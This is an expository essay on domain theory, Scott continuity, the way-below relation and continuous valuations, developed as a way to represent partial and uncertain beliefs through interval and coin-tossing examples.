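# Domain theory and Scott continuity as a foundation for representing uncertain beliefs

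## Ordering states of information

Domain theory is a branch of mathematics about partial information. It studies domains, which are collections of states of information ordered so that one state is above another when it contains all of the other's information, and perhaps more. The American logician Dana Scott began the theory in 1969 to give computer programs a mathematical meaning, and *Domain Theory* (Abramsky and Jung, 1994) describes it as "unambiguously the creation of one man". A running program may have printed half of its output and may never print the rest, so a theory of what programs mean has to treat unfinished results as mathematical objects. Computer scientists later extended the theory to programs that make random choices, and through them to probability. More recently, *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming* (Di Gianantonio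 and Edalat, 2025) uses domains to define conditional probability for a simple probabilistic language.

Beliefs can also be incomplete, though the usual theory of belief makes little allowance for this. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a degree of belief, or credence, and measure it by a number from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians hold that a person's credences ought to form a probability distribution. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, this means that each possibility gets a nonnegative number, the numbers sum to 1, and a proposition gets the sum of the numbers of the possibilities in which it is true. For a fair die, each face gets 1/6, so "the result is even" gets 1/2. Such a distribution assigns an exact number to every proposition. A reasoner who is short of time or evidence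 may have only bounds on those numbers, or numbers for only some propositions, and domains can represent such states.

### Two reasoners and an order

Suppose that a reasoner is reading an endless sequence of binary digits and has so far seen 011. One digit later she has seen 0110. Another reasoner knows only that the probability of some event lies in the interval [0.2, 0.7], and later learns that it lies in [0.3, 0.6]. Both have gained information without losing any. The longer string still begins with 011, and the narrower interval lies inside the wider one.

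The notation x ⊑ y means that y contains all the information in x, and perhaps more. For strings, x ⊑ y means that x is an initial segment of y. For intervals, [a, b] ⊑ [c, d] means that a ≤ c and d ≤ b, so the narrower interval is higher in the order. The closed intervals inside [0, 1], ordered this way, form the interval domain.

A relation ⊑ is a partial order when it meets three conditions: x ⊑ x for every x; if x ⊑ y and y ⊑ z, then x ⊑ z; and if x ⊑ y and y ⊑ x, then x = y. Abramsky (2016), in *Information, Processes and Games*, reads the last condition as a principle of extensionality, under which two states that convey the same information count as one. The order is "partial" because two states need not be comparable. For example, neither [0.2, 0.5] nor [0.4, 0.7] lies above the other, although [0.4, 0.5] lies above both and combines their information. Nothing lies above both [0.2,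 0.3] and [0.6, 0.7], because they contradict each other. The order also does not compare amounts of information. The interval [0.80, 0.81] is far narrower than [0.2, 0.7] but does not lie above it.

Both examples have a bottom element, written ⊥, which lies below every other state and represents no information. Among strings it is the empty string, and among intervals it is [0, 1]. A maximal element is a state with no other state above it. The maximal strings are the infinite sequences, and the maximal intervals are the one-point intervals [r, r], which represent exact numbers. A finite string such as 011 is not maximal, because it gives only the digits so far and leaves later digits unspecified.

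A maximal element is complete but not necessarily correct. If the true probability is 0.65, moving from [0.2, 0.7] to [0.3, 0.6] goes up in the order but excludes the true value. Abramsky points out that a state of a domain can be read as the condition of a computing system itself or as what an observer knows about the system, and that people who work with domains switch between the two readings without harm. Switching is less safe with beliefs, because a domain orders states by their content, and whether that content is true depends on where it came from.

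### Limits of growing information

Toss a fair coin until it first lands heads. What is the probability that this happens on an even-numbered toss? A patient reasoner can work through the tosses one at a time. With probability 1/2 the first toss is heads and the answer is "odd", so the probability of "even" is at most 1/2. With probability 1/4 the sequence begins tails, heads, so the probability of "even" is at least 1/4. Going on in this way gives

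[0, 1] ⊑ [0, 1/2] ⊑ [1/4, 1/2] ⊑ [1/4, 3/8] ⊑ [5/16, 3/8] ⊑ …

The lower end is the total probability of the cases that have come out "even", and the upper end is 1 minus the total probability of the cases that have come out "odd". After n tosses, the interval has width 1/2ⁿ. The only number in all of the intervals is 1/3.

Domain theory describes this limit using only the order. An upper bound of a set of states is a state above all of them, and the supremum is the least upper bound, which lies below every other. The supremum of the chain above is [1/3, 1/3]. According to Abramsky, the least upper bound is chosen because the limit should contain all the information produced at any stage and no other information.

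New information does not always refine what came before, so the theory takes limits of directed sets, which are more general than chains. A directed set is a nonempty set of states in which any two members have a common upper bound that is also in the set. One example is the set of all intervals [a, b] with rational ends and a < 1/3 < b. It contains [0.2, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.5], neither of which refines the other, but it also contains [0.3, 0.4], which refines both. Its supremum is again [1/3, 1/3]. Two people could bound the same probability by different methods and pool their results at any point, and the order of the results would not affect the limit.

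A directed-complete partial order, or dcpo, is a partial order in which every directed set has a supremum. The interval domain is a dcpo. In a directed set of intervals, any two members have a common refinement, so no left end exceeds any right end. The least upper bound of the left ends is therefore no greater than the greatest lower bound of the right ends, and the interval between them is the supremum. Finite and infinite strings together also form a dcpo. Finite strings alone do not, since the chain 0, 00, 000, … has no upper bound among them. Intervals with rational ends also fail to form a dcpo, because a chain of them can shrink to the single point 1/√2, which is not an interval with rational ends. Completeness thus requires ideal states that no reasoner reaches, such as whole infinite sequences and exact irrational probabilities. This requirement is acceptable if simpler states approximate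 the ideal ones from below, a condition that the way-below relation makes exact.

### Properties that finite information can confirm

A reasoner who sees only finitely many digits of an infinite sequence can still settle some questions permanently. After seeing 001, she knows that the sequence contains a 1, and no later digit will change this. But she can never confirm that every digit is 0, however many zeros she sees.

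The Scott-open sets pick out the properties that behave like the first of these. A set U of states is Scott-open when it meets two conditions:

- If x is in U and x ⊑ y, then y is in U.
- If the supremum of a directed set is in U, then some member of the directed set is already in U.

The property *contains a 1* meets both conditions. *Every digit is 0, forever* is true only of the infinite sequence of zeros. It meets the first condition trivially, since no other state lies above that sequence, but it fails the second, because the sequence is the supremum of 0, 00, 000, … and none of these finite strings has the property. For intervals, "the probability is greater than 0.25" is true of [a, b] when a > 0.25, and this property is Scott-open. "The probability is at least 0.3" is true of [a, b] when a ≥ 0.3, and it is not Scott-open, because [0.3, 0.6] has the property but is the supremum of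 [0.2, 0.6], [0.29, 0.6], [0.299, 0.6], …, none of which has it.

*Constructive and Predicative Locale Theory in Univalent Foundations* (2026) follows the computer scientist Michael Smyth in describing Scott-open sets as finitely verifiable properties. This description explains how the sets combine. Any union of Scott-open sets is Scott-open, since confirming any one of the properties confirms that at least one holds. Any finite intersection is Scott-open too, since a reasoner can confirm the properties one after another. An infinite intersection may not be Scott-open, because confirming infinitely many properties in turn has no last step. For example, "the nth digit is 0" is confirmable for each n, but the conjunction of these properties, "every digit is 0", is the unconfirmable property above.

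*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly 2017) turns this reading into a theorem about inquiry. It takes a set of possible worlds, such as all infinite binary sequences, and lets the inquirer see longer and longer initial segments of the true one. A hypothesis is verifiable if some method never draws a false conclusion and comes to believe the hypothesis if and only if it is true. The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, which in this example are the Scott-open sets of finite and infinite strings, restricted to their infinite members. The hypothesis "every digit is 0" is not open, so a reasoner who wants to come to believe it when it is true must risk being wrong. If she conjectures it until a 1 appears and then rejects it, she will eventually be right whatever the sequence is, but she can never be certain that every digit is 0.

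"Confirmable" here means that a finite amount of information is enough to establish that a property holds, even if no algorithm can do so. One example, given a numbering of all programs, is the property that a sequence starts with n zeros and then a 1, where program n never halts. This property is Scott-open because the digits up to the first 1 determine whether it holds. But no algorithm can confirm it in every case where it holds, because that would require detecting every program that runs forever. Conversely, Spreen (2014), in *On effective topological spaces*, notes that on Scott domains with a suitable computable presentation, every semidecidable property (one that an algorithm can confirm whenever it holds) is open, but that this fails for more general spaces.

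The confirmable properties also determine the states. If [a, b] is not below [c, d], then either c < a or d > b, so some property of the form "greater than t" or "less than t" is true of the first interval but not the second. A state can therefore be identified with the set of Scott-open properties it has. *Domain Theory and the Logic of Observable Properties* (2011) builds a program logic on this idea, in which points are constructed from properties.

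### Functions that respect finite information

If an event has a probability in [0.2, 0.7], then the probability that it happens in both of two independent trials lies in [0.04, 0.49]. Refining the first interval to [0.3, 0.6] refines the second to [0.09, 0.36]. A function f that preserves refinement in this way, so that x ⊑ y implies f(x) ⊑ f(y), is monotone. Replacing each interval with its midpoint is not monotone. It sends [0.2, 0.7] to exactly 0.45 and the refinement [0.3, 0.5] to exactly 0.4, so a reasoner who learns more has to retract the earlier answer.

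A Scott-continuous function f is a monotone function that preserves the suprema of directed sets. Applying f to the supremum of a directed set gives the same result as applying f to each element and taking the supremum of the results. Squaring an interval is Scott-continuous, but some monotone functions are not. Suppose a function has two possible outputs, ⊥, read as "no answer", and "yes" above it. It sends every finite string to "no answer" and every infinite string to "yes". The function is monotone, since nothing lies strictly above an infinite string. It returns "no answer" for each of 0, 00, 000, …, so the supremum of those outputs is "no answer", but it returns "yes" for the infinite sequence of zeros. A device that computed this function would have to read the whole infinite input before returning "yes".

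Jung (2021), in *Some topics in domain theory*, calls the underlying idea "Scott's thesis". A computation that terminates can have consulted its input only finitely often, so a finite part of the input must be enough to determine the output. Equivalently, in terms of properties, a function is Scott-continuous exactly when, for every Scott-open set of outputs, the inputs that it maps into that set form a Scott-open set. In the example just given, the inputs that lead to "yes" are the infinite strings, which do not form a Scott-open set.

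Continuity makes some simple questions impossible to decide in every case. Suppose a reasoner computes a probability by narrower and narrower intervals and wants a rule that always decides, at least in the limit, whether the probability is 1/2 or more. The rule would have to return "yes" at [1/2, 1/2]. By continuity, it would already return "yes" at some interval of positive width around 1/2. That interval also lies below [r, r] for numbers r slightly less than 1/2, so monotonicity would force the rule to return "yes" there too, which is wrong. At best, a continuous rule can return the correct answer on either side of 1/2 and no answer at 1/2 itself.

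Scott came to continuity through functions that take other functions as inputs. In October 1969, while visiting Christopher Strachey's Programming Research Group at Oxford, he wrote the manuscript later published as Scott (1993), *A type-theoretical alternative to ISWIM, CUCH, OWHY*. It adds an "undefined" element to the ordinary values and orders values by how defined they are, an idea Scott credits to earlier work on recursive functions. Scott found monotone functions "almost correct, but not quite", because a function on the whole numbers is an infinite object, and a procedure that receives one as input can use only finitely many of its values.

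The manuscript also argued that the untyped lambda calculus, a formal language in which any function may take any function as input, including itself, had no mathematical meaning. A model of it seems to need a collection D that matches the collection of functions from D to D, but there are always too many functions if D has more than one element. A month later Scott saw that the continuous functions are few enough, a discovery he called "both gratifying and embarrassing". *Outline of a Mathematical Theory of Computation* (Scott, 1970) announced the resulting model. Continuity also gives recursive definitions a meaning, as least fixed points. However, continuity is a weaker condition than the computability it stands in for, so a belief that depends continuously on the evidence may be one that no machine can compute.

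### Three ways to refine a belief

The step from [0.2, 0.7] to [0.3, 0.6] looks like a plain case of refining a belief. It could describe quite different events.

One of them is **computing a fixed probability more precisely**. The rules of the coin-tossing game fix the probability of "even" at 1/3 before anyone calculates it. A reasoner who narrows the interval from [1/4, 1/2] to [5/16, 3/8] has learned nothing new about the coin. Abramsky asks how computation can yield information if the input already implies the output, and part of his answer is that computation makes implicit information explicit. This is a gain for a reasoner with limited time, and the interval domain describes it well because the states form an increasing chain with one exact number at the top.

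**Narrowing a set of distributions**, by contrast, requires new information. Suppose that a factory makes biased coins, and that a reasoner knows only that the chance of heads for his coin is between 0.2 and 0.7. An engineer then tells him that the machine cannot produce a chance below 0.3 or above 0.6, so he removes the candidate distributions outside that range. Each candidate was already exact (one gives heads 0.4 and tails 0.6), and he could not have removed any by calculating from what he knew before. The process need not end in a single number. If the engineer has nothing to add, the reasoner may stay at [0.3, 0.6] permanently, whereas in the tossing game an interval of that width would only mean that he had stopped early.

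**Learning from evidence** need not do either of these things. Suppose a reasoner has one of two coins, one with chance 0.2 of heads and the other with chance 0.7, and gives credence 1/2 to each possibility. His credence that the next toss will be heads is then 0.45. He tosses the coin and sees heads. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, he drops the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescales the rest to sum to 1. His credences of 0.1 in "first coin and heads" and 0.35 in "second coin and heads" become 2/9 and 7/9, and his credence in heads on the following toss rises to about 0.59.

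He has not ruled out either coin, since both can land heads. Genin and Kelly point out that a random sample is often logically compatible with every candidate distribution, which distinguishes statistical evidence from the engineer's kind. He has not made his old credence more precise either, because 0.45 and the number that replaced it are both exact. In the interval domain, [0.45, 0.45] and the one-point interval near 0.59 are both maximal, so neither lies above the other. But his record of tosses did move up in the information order, from the empty string to a string of length one. The rule that turns the record into an exact credence is therefore not monotone, and so not Scott-continuous.

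## Finite approximation and the way-below relation

In the coin-tossing game, the reasoner's intervals converge to 1/3 without reaching it. Both [1/4, 1/2] and [1/3, 1/2] lie below the exact answer [1/3, 1/3]. The reasoner knows the bound [1/4, 1/2] after two tosses, and any other method that converges to 1/3 must also eventually produce an interval inside [1/4, 1/2]. She never knows the bound [1/3, 1/2], because her lower ends 1/4, 5/16, 21/64, … all stay below 1/3.

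A state x is way below y, written x ≪ y, when every directed set whose supremum is at or above y contains a state at or above x. *Domain Theory in Univalent Foundations II* (de Jong and Escardó, 2024) credits Scott with the reading that every computation of y must at some stage print x or something better. For example, [1/4, 1/2] ≪ [1/3, 1/3], but [1/3, 1/2] is not way below [1/3, 1/3].

If x ≪ y, then x ⊑ y, because {y} is a directed set with supremum y. Every state below x is then also way below every state above y. However, a state need not be way below itself. Abramsky and Jung suggest reading x ≪ y as "x is a lot simpler than y", so a state is simple only relative to another state. For example, the interval [1/3, 1/2] is way below [0.4, 0.4] but not way below [1/3, 1/3].

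### Lower bounds, intervals and strings

Each number from 0 to 1 can be read as a lower bound on an unknown quantity, so a larger number carries more information. Under the usual order, x ≪ y exactly when x < y or x = 0. If x < y and a set of numbers has a supremum of at least y, some member must exceed x, since otherwise x would be an upper bound smaller than the supremum. A positive x is not way below itself. For example, the numbers 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, … have supremum 0.5, but none of them reaches 0.5. Zero is way below every number, including itself, because it is the bottom element and any nonempty set contains a number at or above it.

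For closed intervals of real numbers, [a, b] ≪ [c, d] exactly when [c, d] lies in the interior of [a, b], that is, when a < c and d < b. *Constructive Domains with Classical Witnesses* (Pattinson and Mohammadian, 2021) proves this for intervals with rational endpoints. The interval [c, d] is the supremum of the slightly wider intervals [c − 1/2ⁿ, d + 1/2ⁿ], so if [a, b] ≪ [c, d], one of these must fit inside [a, b], which leaves a gap on each side. Conversely, suppose there is a gap on each side and a chain of intervals shrinks to a limit inside [c, d]. The left endpoints eventually exceed a and the right endpoints eventually drop below b, so some interval in the chain lies inside [a, b]. Strict inequalities also characterize the way-below relation between simple assignments of probability and more detailed ones.

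When all the intervals lie inside [0, 1], the ends 0 and 1 need no gap, because no interval can start below 0 or end above 1. For example, [0, 1/2] ≪ [1/4, 3/8]. In the coin-tossing game, each toss moves only one end of the interval, so after the first toss each interval is way below the one two tosses later but not the next one.

Each finite string of binary digits is way below itself. Any directed set of strings is a chain, and if its supremum begins with 011, then some string in the chain already begins with 011. So x ≪ y exactly when x is a finite initial segment of y. An infinite sequence is not way below itself, because it is the supremum of its finite initial segments.

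A state is compact when it is way below itself. A reasoner who reads digits acquires compact information, since any process that converges on 011 must eventually produce exactly 011. The interval domain has only one compact state, its bottom element [0, 1]. A process with limit [0.3, 0.6] may pass through [0.29, 0.61], [0.299, 0.601], … without ever producing [0.3, 0.6].

### Building every state from approximations

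A continuous domain is a dcpo in which, for every state x, the states way below x form a directed set with supremum x. A basis is a set of states such that, for every state x, the members of the basis way below x form a directed set with supremum x. The finite strings are a basis for the domain of finite and infinite strings, and the intervals with rational endpoints are a basis for the interval domain. Both bases are countable, although each domain has uncountably many states.

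A countable basis addresses the worry that completeness adds ideal states that no reasoner reaches. For example, the exact probability 1/√2 is such a state, but the rational intervals around it determine it completely. More generally, Abramsky and Jung show that x ⊑ y exactly when every basis element way below x is also way below y. Basis elements need not be simple in any everyday sense. Intervals whose endpoints are irrational or equal to 0 or 1 also form a basis. Rational endpoints are useful because they have finite descriptions, a property that the order does not encode.

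With a basis, Scott continuity can also be stated in terms of tolerances. Suppose a reasoner wants the square of an unknown number to within 0.01, and the number is in fact 0.5. The target [0.24, 0.26] is way below [0.25, 0.25], so by continuity some interval way below [0.5, 0.5] is a precise enough input. For example, [0.495, 0.505] is precise enough because its square is about [0.245, 0.255]. Finite approximations to the input determine every approximation to the output in this way, so a continuous function's values on a basis determine all its other values.

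Continuous domains also have the interpolation property: if x ≪ y, then some basis element z satisfies x ≪ z ≪ y. For example, [0.25, 0.65] fits between [0.2, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.6]. Such a z always exists because, in a continuous domain, the states a for which some a′ satisfies a ≪ a′ ≪ y form a directed set with supremum y. If x ≪ y, some a in this set is at or above x, so the corresponding a′ satisfies x ≪ a′ ≪ y. A process that converges on y must therefore reach a state at or above z, and x is way below that state.

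### Two chains with one limit

Some dcpos lack these approximations. One example consists of two copies of the natural numbers, a₀ ⊑ a₁ ⊑ a₂ ⊑ … and b₀ ⊑ b₁ ⊑ b₂ ⊑ …, with no a comparable to any b, and a state ⊤ above them all. Every directed set has a supremum, so this is a dcpo. The b's have supremum ⊤, which lies above every state, but no b lies above any a, so no a is way below any state. The same argument with the chains exchanged excludes every b. ⊤ is not way below itself either, because neither chain reaches it. As Abramsky and Jung point out, then, no state in this dcpo is way below any other. In particular, nothing approximates ⊤, so the dcpo is not continuous.

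Suppose two inquirers approach ⊤ along different chains. The one who has reached a₁₀₀ has no information that implies even b₀, and only ⊤ contains what both have found. In the limit they nevertheless hold the same belief, though neither could have predicted this by comparing records at any finite stage. ⊤ does have confirmable (Scott-open) properties, such as "at or above a₅, or at or above b₇", but every such property must eventually hold along both chains. The inquirers can therefore reach ⊤ by accumulating information, but no particular finite information is necessary for reaching it.

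*Computation as uncertainty reduction* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022) orders [0, 1] so that information increases as a number approaches 1/2 from either side, and shows that nothing is way below 1/2. If we read numbers under 1/2 as lower bounds on an unknown quantity and numbers over 1/2 as upper bounds, then rising lower bounds and falling upper bounds reach the same limit in this order. The evidence does not support treating these limits as the same, because the lower bounds 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, … establish only that the quantity is at least 1/2. In the interval domain, the lower bounds alone converge on [1/2, 1], and the upper bounds alone converge on [0, 1/2].

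In dcpos of this kind, Hack and colleagues still count a state as computable if a program can approach it along some suitable directed set of finitely described states, even when nothing is way below the state. However, they argue that this weaker structure does not support a definition of computable functions. That is a serious loss for a theory of belief, because a reasoner needs to draw conclusions from partial beliefs as well as hold them.

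### Programs that list approximations

The way-below relation, as described so far, specifies what finite information is enough, but not whether a program can find it. To address this, Di Gianantonio and Edalat use effectively given domains, which have a numbered basis b₀, b₁, b₂, … for which a program can decide, for any m and n, whether bₘ ≪ bₙ. For rational intervals, the program only has to compare fractions. *How Much Partiality Is Needed for a Theory of Computability?* (2023) uses a weaker definition, in which the program need only list the pairs for which bₘ ≪ bₙ holds, so it may never report that the relation fails for a given pair.

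A state x is a computable element when a program can list the basis elements way below x. The program may run forever and list them in any order, but it must eventually list each of them and nothing else. For example, an infinite binary sequence is computable exactly when a program can print its digits in order. There are only countably many programs, so most infinite sequences and most exact probabilities are not computable.

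Hack and colleagues prove that in a domain with a suitable basis, x is computable if a program can list any one directed set of basis elements whose supremum is x. A second program can then list every basis element that is way below some member of that set. This list includes every basis element b ≪ x. By interpolation, b ≪ z ≪ x for some z, and the directed set must contain an element at or above z. Since b is way below that element, the second program lists b.

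The coin-tossing game provides such a route to 1/3. After four tosses the reasoner has the interval [5/16, 3/8], or [0.3125, 0.375]. This lies in the interior of [0.3, 0.4], so the second program can list [0.3, 0.4]. It will never list [0.2, 0.3], but one cannot tell from a finite part of the list alone that an interval will never appear.

### Bounds from one side and from both

How much a reasoner can learn from a computable state depends on the domain that represents the answer. Let r be a number between 0 and 1. In the usual order on [0, 1], r is a computable element when a program can print a nondecreasing sequence of rational numbers that converges to r. *Nearly Computable Numbers with Additional Properties* (Hertling and Janicki, 2026) calls such numbers left-computable. In the interval domain, [r, r] is a computable element only when a program can also print upper bounds that converge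 to r, which makes r a computable real number in the ordinary sense. Hertling and Janicki note that a number is computable exactly when both it and its negative are left-computable, and that some left-computable numbers are not computable.

For example, number all programs 1, 2, 3, …, and let h be the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which program n eventually halts. We can approximate h from below by running more and more of the programs for more and more steps, adding 1/2ⁿ whenever program n halts. No program can produce upper bounds that converge to h. If one could, we could decide whether any program n halts by waiting until the upper and lower bounds were less than 1/2ⁿ apart. If program n had not halted by then, it never would, because its halting would push the total past the upper bound. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program.

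A reasoner who sees only the rising total cannot estimate how far it is below h. Suppose programs 1 and 5 have halted, giving a total of 17/32 that has not changed for a million steps. h may be only slightly larger, or program 2 may still halt and raise the total by 1/4.

Lower bounds that are very accurate infinitely often may still not help an observer who cannot tell which ones are accurate. *Regainingly approximable numbers and sets* (2023) studies numbers with a rising approximation whose nth term is within 1/2ⁿ of the limit for infinitely many n, though it may converge arbitrarily slowly in between. Every computable number has such an approximation, and *Benign approximations and non-speedability* (2023) notes that some noncomputable numbers do too. For those noncomputable numbers, no program can identify infinitely many of the accurate terms, because it could then use them to compute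 the number.

A shrinking interval shows how large the error can be at each step. If r lies in [0.3, 0.4], the midpoint 0.35 is off by at most 0.05. Pattinson and Mohammadian use the square root of 2 as an example. Newton's method replaces an upper estimate s with the average of s and 2/s, and 2/s is always a lower estimate. Starting from s = 3/2, the interval is [4/3, 3/2]. The next one is [24/17, 17/12], with width 1/204, or about 0.005. After five steps, the width is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. They compare this with a bound calculated in advance, which guarantees only that the error after five steps is below about 0.0052. A sharper analysis of Newton's method would reduce this difference, but a reasoner with the interval does not need one, because the interval's width bounds the error.

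Neither kind of bound includes a rate of convergence. For that, a reasoner needs a modulus of convergence, a function that gives, for each n, a stage after which the error is at most 1/2ⁿ. If she knows that her intervals shrink to a point, she can find such a stage by running the program until the interval is narrow enough. This search always ends, but she cannot determine from the intervals beforehand how long it will take, which matters if she has a deadline. If the limit is instead [0.3, 0.6], a search for an interval of width 0.01 never ends, and its early stages may be identical to those of a search that succeeds.

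## Probability assigned to observable events

After two tosses in the coin-tossing game, the probability is 1/4 that the game ended on an even toss, 1/2 that it ended on an odd toss, and 1/4 that it is unfinished. This distribution gives the interval [1/4, 1/2], whose width is the probability that the game is unfinished. To represent the distribution directly, we must assign probability to partial results as well as complete ones. The simplest domain that allows this consists of the three states ⊥, true and false. The state ⊥ means "no answer yet" and lies below both answers, and neither answer lies below the other.

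### Continuous valuations

Standard probability theory assigns numbers to the Borel sets, the smallest family of sets that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. Domain theory assigns numbers only to the open sets, which are the properties that finite information can confirm. Moshier and Jung (2003) defend this choice in *A Logic for Probabilities in Semantics*, arguing that open sets correspond to semidecidable properties, the ones that matter for reasoning about programs.

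A continuous valuation on a domain is a function ν that gives each Scott-open set a number from 0 to 1 and meets four conditions:

- ν(∅) = 0.
- If U ⊆ V, then ν(U) ≤ ν(V) (monotonicity).
- ν(U) + ν(V) = ν(U ∪ V) + ν(U ∩ V) (modularity).
- If U is the union of a directed family of open sets, then ν(U) is the supremum of the values of ν on the members of the family (Scott continuity).

Modularity takes the place of the additivity required of measures. When U and V are disjoint, it reduces to ν(U ∪ V) = ν(U) + ν(V). The general form is necessary because the complement of an open set is usually not open, so two overlapping open sets may not split into disjoint open pieces.

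Scott continuity requires the probability of an observable property to equal the probability of confirming it in finite time. If a fair coin generates an endless sequence of binary digits, a 1 appears among the first n digits with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so "contains a 1" must have probability 1. On the domain of lower bounds on an unknown quantity, a reasoner violates Scott continuity if she gives probability 1 to "greater than 0.5" but probability 0 to "greater than 0.5 + ε" for every positive ε. Her probabilities can still meet the other three conditions. But any lower bound that confirms "greater than 0.5" also confirms "greater than 0.5 + ε" for some ε, so she is certain of a property that she has no chance of confirming.

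The domain {⊥, true, false} has five open sets: the empty set, {true}, {false}, {true, false} and the whole domain. The set {⊥} is not open, since no amount of waiting can confirm that an answer will never come. Suppose a reasoner puts mass 0.3 on true, 0.2 on false and 0.5 on ⊥. Her valuation gives the five open sets the values 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. We can recover the mass on ⊥ by subtracting the value of {true, false} from the value of the whole domain, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Jung and Tix (1998) point out in *The Troublesome Probabilistic Powerdomain* that, on any finite domain, the mass at a state x is the value of the set of states at or above x minus the value of the set of states strictly above it.

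A point valuation δ(x) gives 1 to every open set that contains x and 0 to every other open set. It represents certainty that the result is at least x. A simple valuation is a finite sum of point valuations with nonnegative weights that total at most 1, such as 0.3δ(true) + 0.2δ(false) + 0.5δ(⊥).

The set of all continuous valuations on a domain is its probabilistic powerdomain. Jung and Tix credit the first definition to Saheb-Djahromi (1980), who required a total mass of 1. Jones and Plotkin (1989), in *A probabilistic powerdomain of evaluations*, extended the construction to all dcpos and developed a theory of integration for it. Their version also allows totals below 1, so a missing answer can be represented either by mass on ⊥ or by unassigned mass.

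Moshier and Jung build a logic from statements of the form "this property holds with probability greater than q", and they warn against taking the label "observable" too literally once programs make random choices. One run of a random program can show that the output is "true", but it cannot show that the probability of "true" is greater than 0.3. Establishing that requires analysing the program, or running it many times and accepting some risk of error.

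### Moving mass upward

Valuations have an information order of their own, the stochastic order. One valuation lies below another, written μ ⊑ ν, when μ(U) ≤ ν(U) for every open set U. Suppose that the reasoner above works for longer and ends up with mass 0.5 on true, 0.4 on false and 0.1 on ⊥. Every open set has at least as much probability as before:

| Open set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
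| {true} | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| {false} | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| {true, false} | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| whole domain | 1 | 1 |

If every undecided case will eventually turn out true or false, then, as in the coin-tossing game, a valuation with mass t on true and f on false puts the probability of "true" in the interval [t, 1 − f]. The reasoner's interval has narrowed from [0.3, 0.8] to [0.5, 0.6]. One valuation of total mass 1 on {⊥, true, false} lies below another exactly when its interval contains the other's, so these valuations are the interval domain in another form.

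The complete distributions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) on true and false are incomparable, because the second assigns a higher probability to true and a lower one to false. Whether this counts against the order as an account of learning is a separate question.

The table suggests that the reasoner took some mass from ⊥ and moved it up to the two answers. The splitting lemma, which Jones proved, shows that every increase in the order has this form. Let μ be a simple valuation with masses rₘ at states m, and let ν be a simple valuation on the same continuous domain with masses sₙ at states n. Then μ ⊑ ν exactly when there are nonnegative numbers tₘₙ, the amounts to move from m to n, such that

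- the amounts leaving each m add up to rₘ;
- the amounts arriving at each n add up to at most sₙ;
- tₘₙ is positive only if m ⊑ n.

In the example, the masses on true and false stay where they are. Of the 0.5 on ⊥, 0.2 moves to true, 0.2 moves to false and 0.1 stays on ⊥. No such plan exists from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), because it would have to move mass from false to true.

One half of the lemma is easy. An open set contains every state above each of its members, so mass that moves upward never leaves it, and its probability cannot fall. For the other half, Jung and Tix consider a plan that places as much of the mass of μ as possible. If some mass at a state m₀ remains unplaced, they trace the states it could reach, either directly or by displacing other mass that could move elsewhere. If one of these states has spare capacity, shifting a little mass along the route allows more to be placed,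 so the plan was not the best possible. If none does, the traced states yield an open set to which μ gives more probability than ν does, which contradicts μ ⊑ ν.

In the coin-tossing game, each further toss moves half of the mass on ⊥ to one of the two answers. The supremum of these valuations assigns each open set the supremum of the values they give it, which puts 1/3 on true, 2/3 on false and nothing on ⊥. As before, the reasoner is computing a fixed probability more precisely, but the valuation also shows where her remaining uncertainty comes from.

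### Finite approximations to a distribution

In 1993, Kirch gave a criterion for when a simple valuation μ is a finite approximation to a valuation ν in the sense of the way-below relation, written μ ≪ ν. Di Gianantonio and Edalat use this criterion in their framework. Suppose μ has positive masses rᵢ at states dᵢ. Then μ ≪ ν exactly when, for every nonempty set of the dᵢ, the total mass of that set under μ is strictly less than the probability ν assigns to the states that have at least one member of the set way below them. In the subprobability form of the criterion, μ and ν can have any total mass up to 1.

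The example narrowly fails this test. Each state of {⊥, true, false} is way below itself and everything above it, so the criterion requires 0.3 < 0.5 for true, 0.2 < 0.4 for false and 0.5 < 0.9 for the two together. These inequalities hold, but selecting all three states requires 1 < 1, which is false. The example fails because the later valuation is the supremum of copies of itself scaled down by 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …. Each copy has total mass below 1, so none of them lies above the earlier valuation. If the earlier valuation has 0.4 on ⊥ instead of 0.5, it passes, because the selections that include ⊥ then have masses 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, all less than 1.

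If every valuation must have total mass 1, the scaled-down copies are excluded and the original example passes too. *Domains and Stochastic Processes* (Mislove, 2018) gives the corresponding condition, that the total mass arriving at each state other than ⊥ must be strictly less than the mass there. Moving 0.15 from ⊥ to each answer brings 0.45 to true and 0.35 to false, below the 0.5 and 0.4 available. This agrees with the interval domain, where [0.3, 0.8] ≪ [0.5, 0.6] because there is a gap on each side. Which valuations count as finite approximations therefore depends on whether a reasoner may leave some mass unassigned.

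Jones also proved that the probabilistic powerdomain of a continuous domain is itself continuous, with the simple valuations as a basis. Di Gianantonio and Edalat note that simple valuations with rational masses on a countable basis of the original domain are enough to form a basis, so the new basis is countable too. If a program can decide the way-below relation on the original basis, it can also decide the relation for these valuations, since Kirch's criterion requires only finitely many comparisons between sums. Combining the construction with spaces of functions is much harder.

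### Ordinary distributions and measures

A distribution with all of its mass on true and false is a maximal element of the domain of valuations, because true and false have no elements above them to which the mass could move. Likewise, a distribution on [0, 1] becomes a maximal valuation on the interval domain, with all of its mass on the one-point intervals [r, r]. *Domain theory and integration* (Edalat, 1994) embeds the probability measures on any compact metric space among the maximal valuations on the domain of the space's nonempty compact subsets, ordered by reverse inclusion. Mislove describes a similar result for Polish spaces, such as the real line, which have a countable dense subset and a metric in which every Cauchy sequence converges. Each Polish space is the set of maximal elements of some domain with a countable basis, and the probability measures on the space are the maximal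 elements of the domain of probability measures on that domain.

A valuation assigns probabilities only to open properties, which are those that finite information can confirm, but these probabilities often determine those of other properties. For example, "no 1 ever appears" is not open for a generator that prints binary digits, but any measure that agrees with the valuation must give it 1 minus the probability of "a 1 appears". Examining more and more cases gives lower bounds on the probability that a 1 appears, and therefore upper bounds on the probability that no 1 ever appears. The same procedure does not give lower bounds on the probability that no 1 ever appears.

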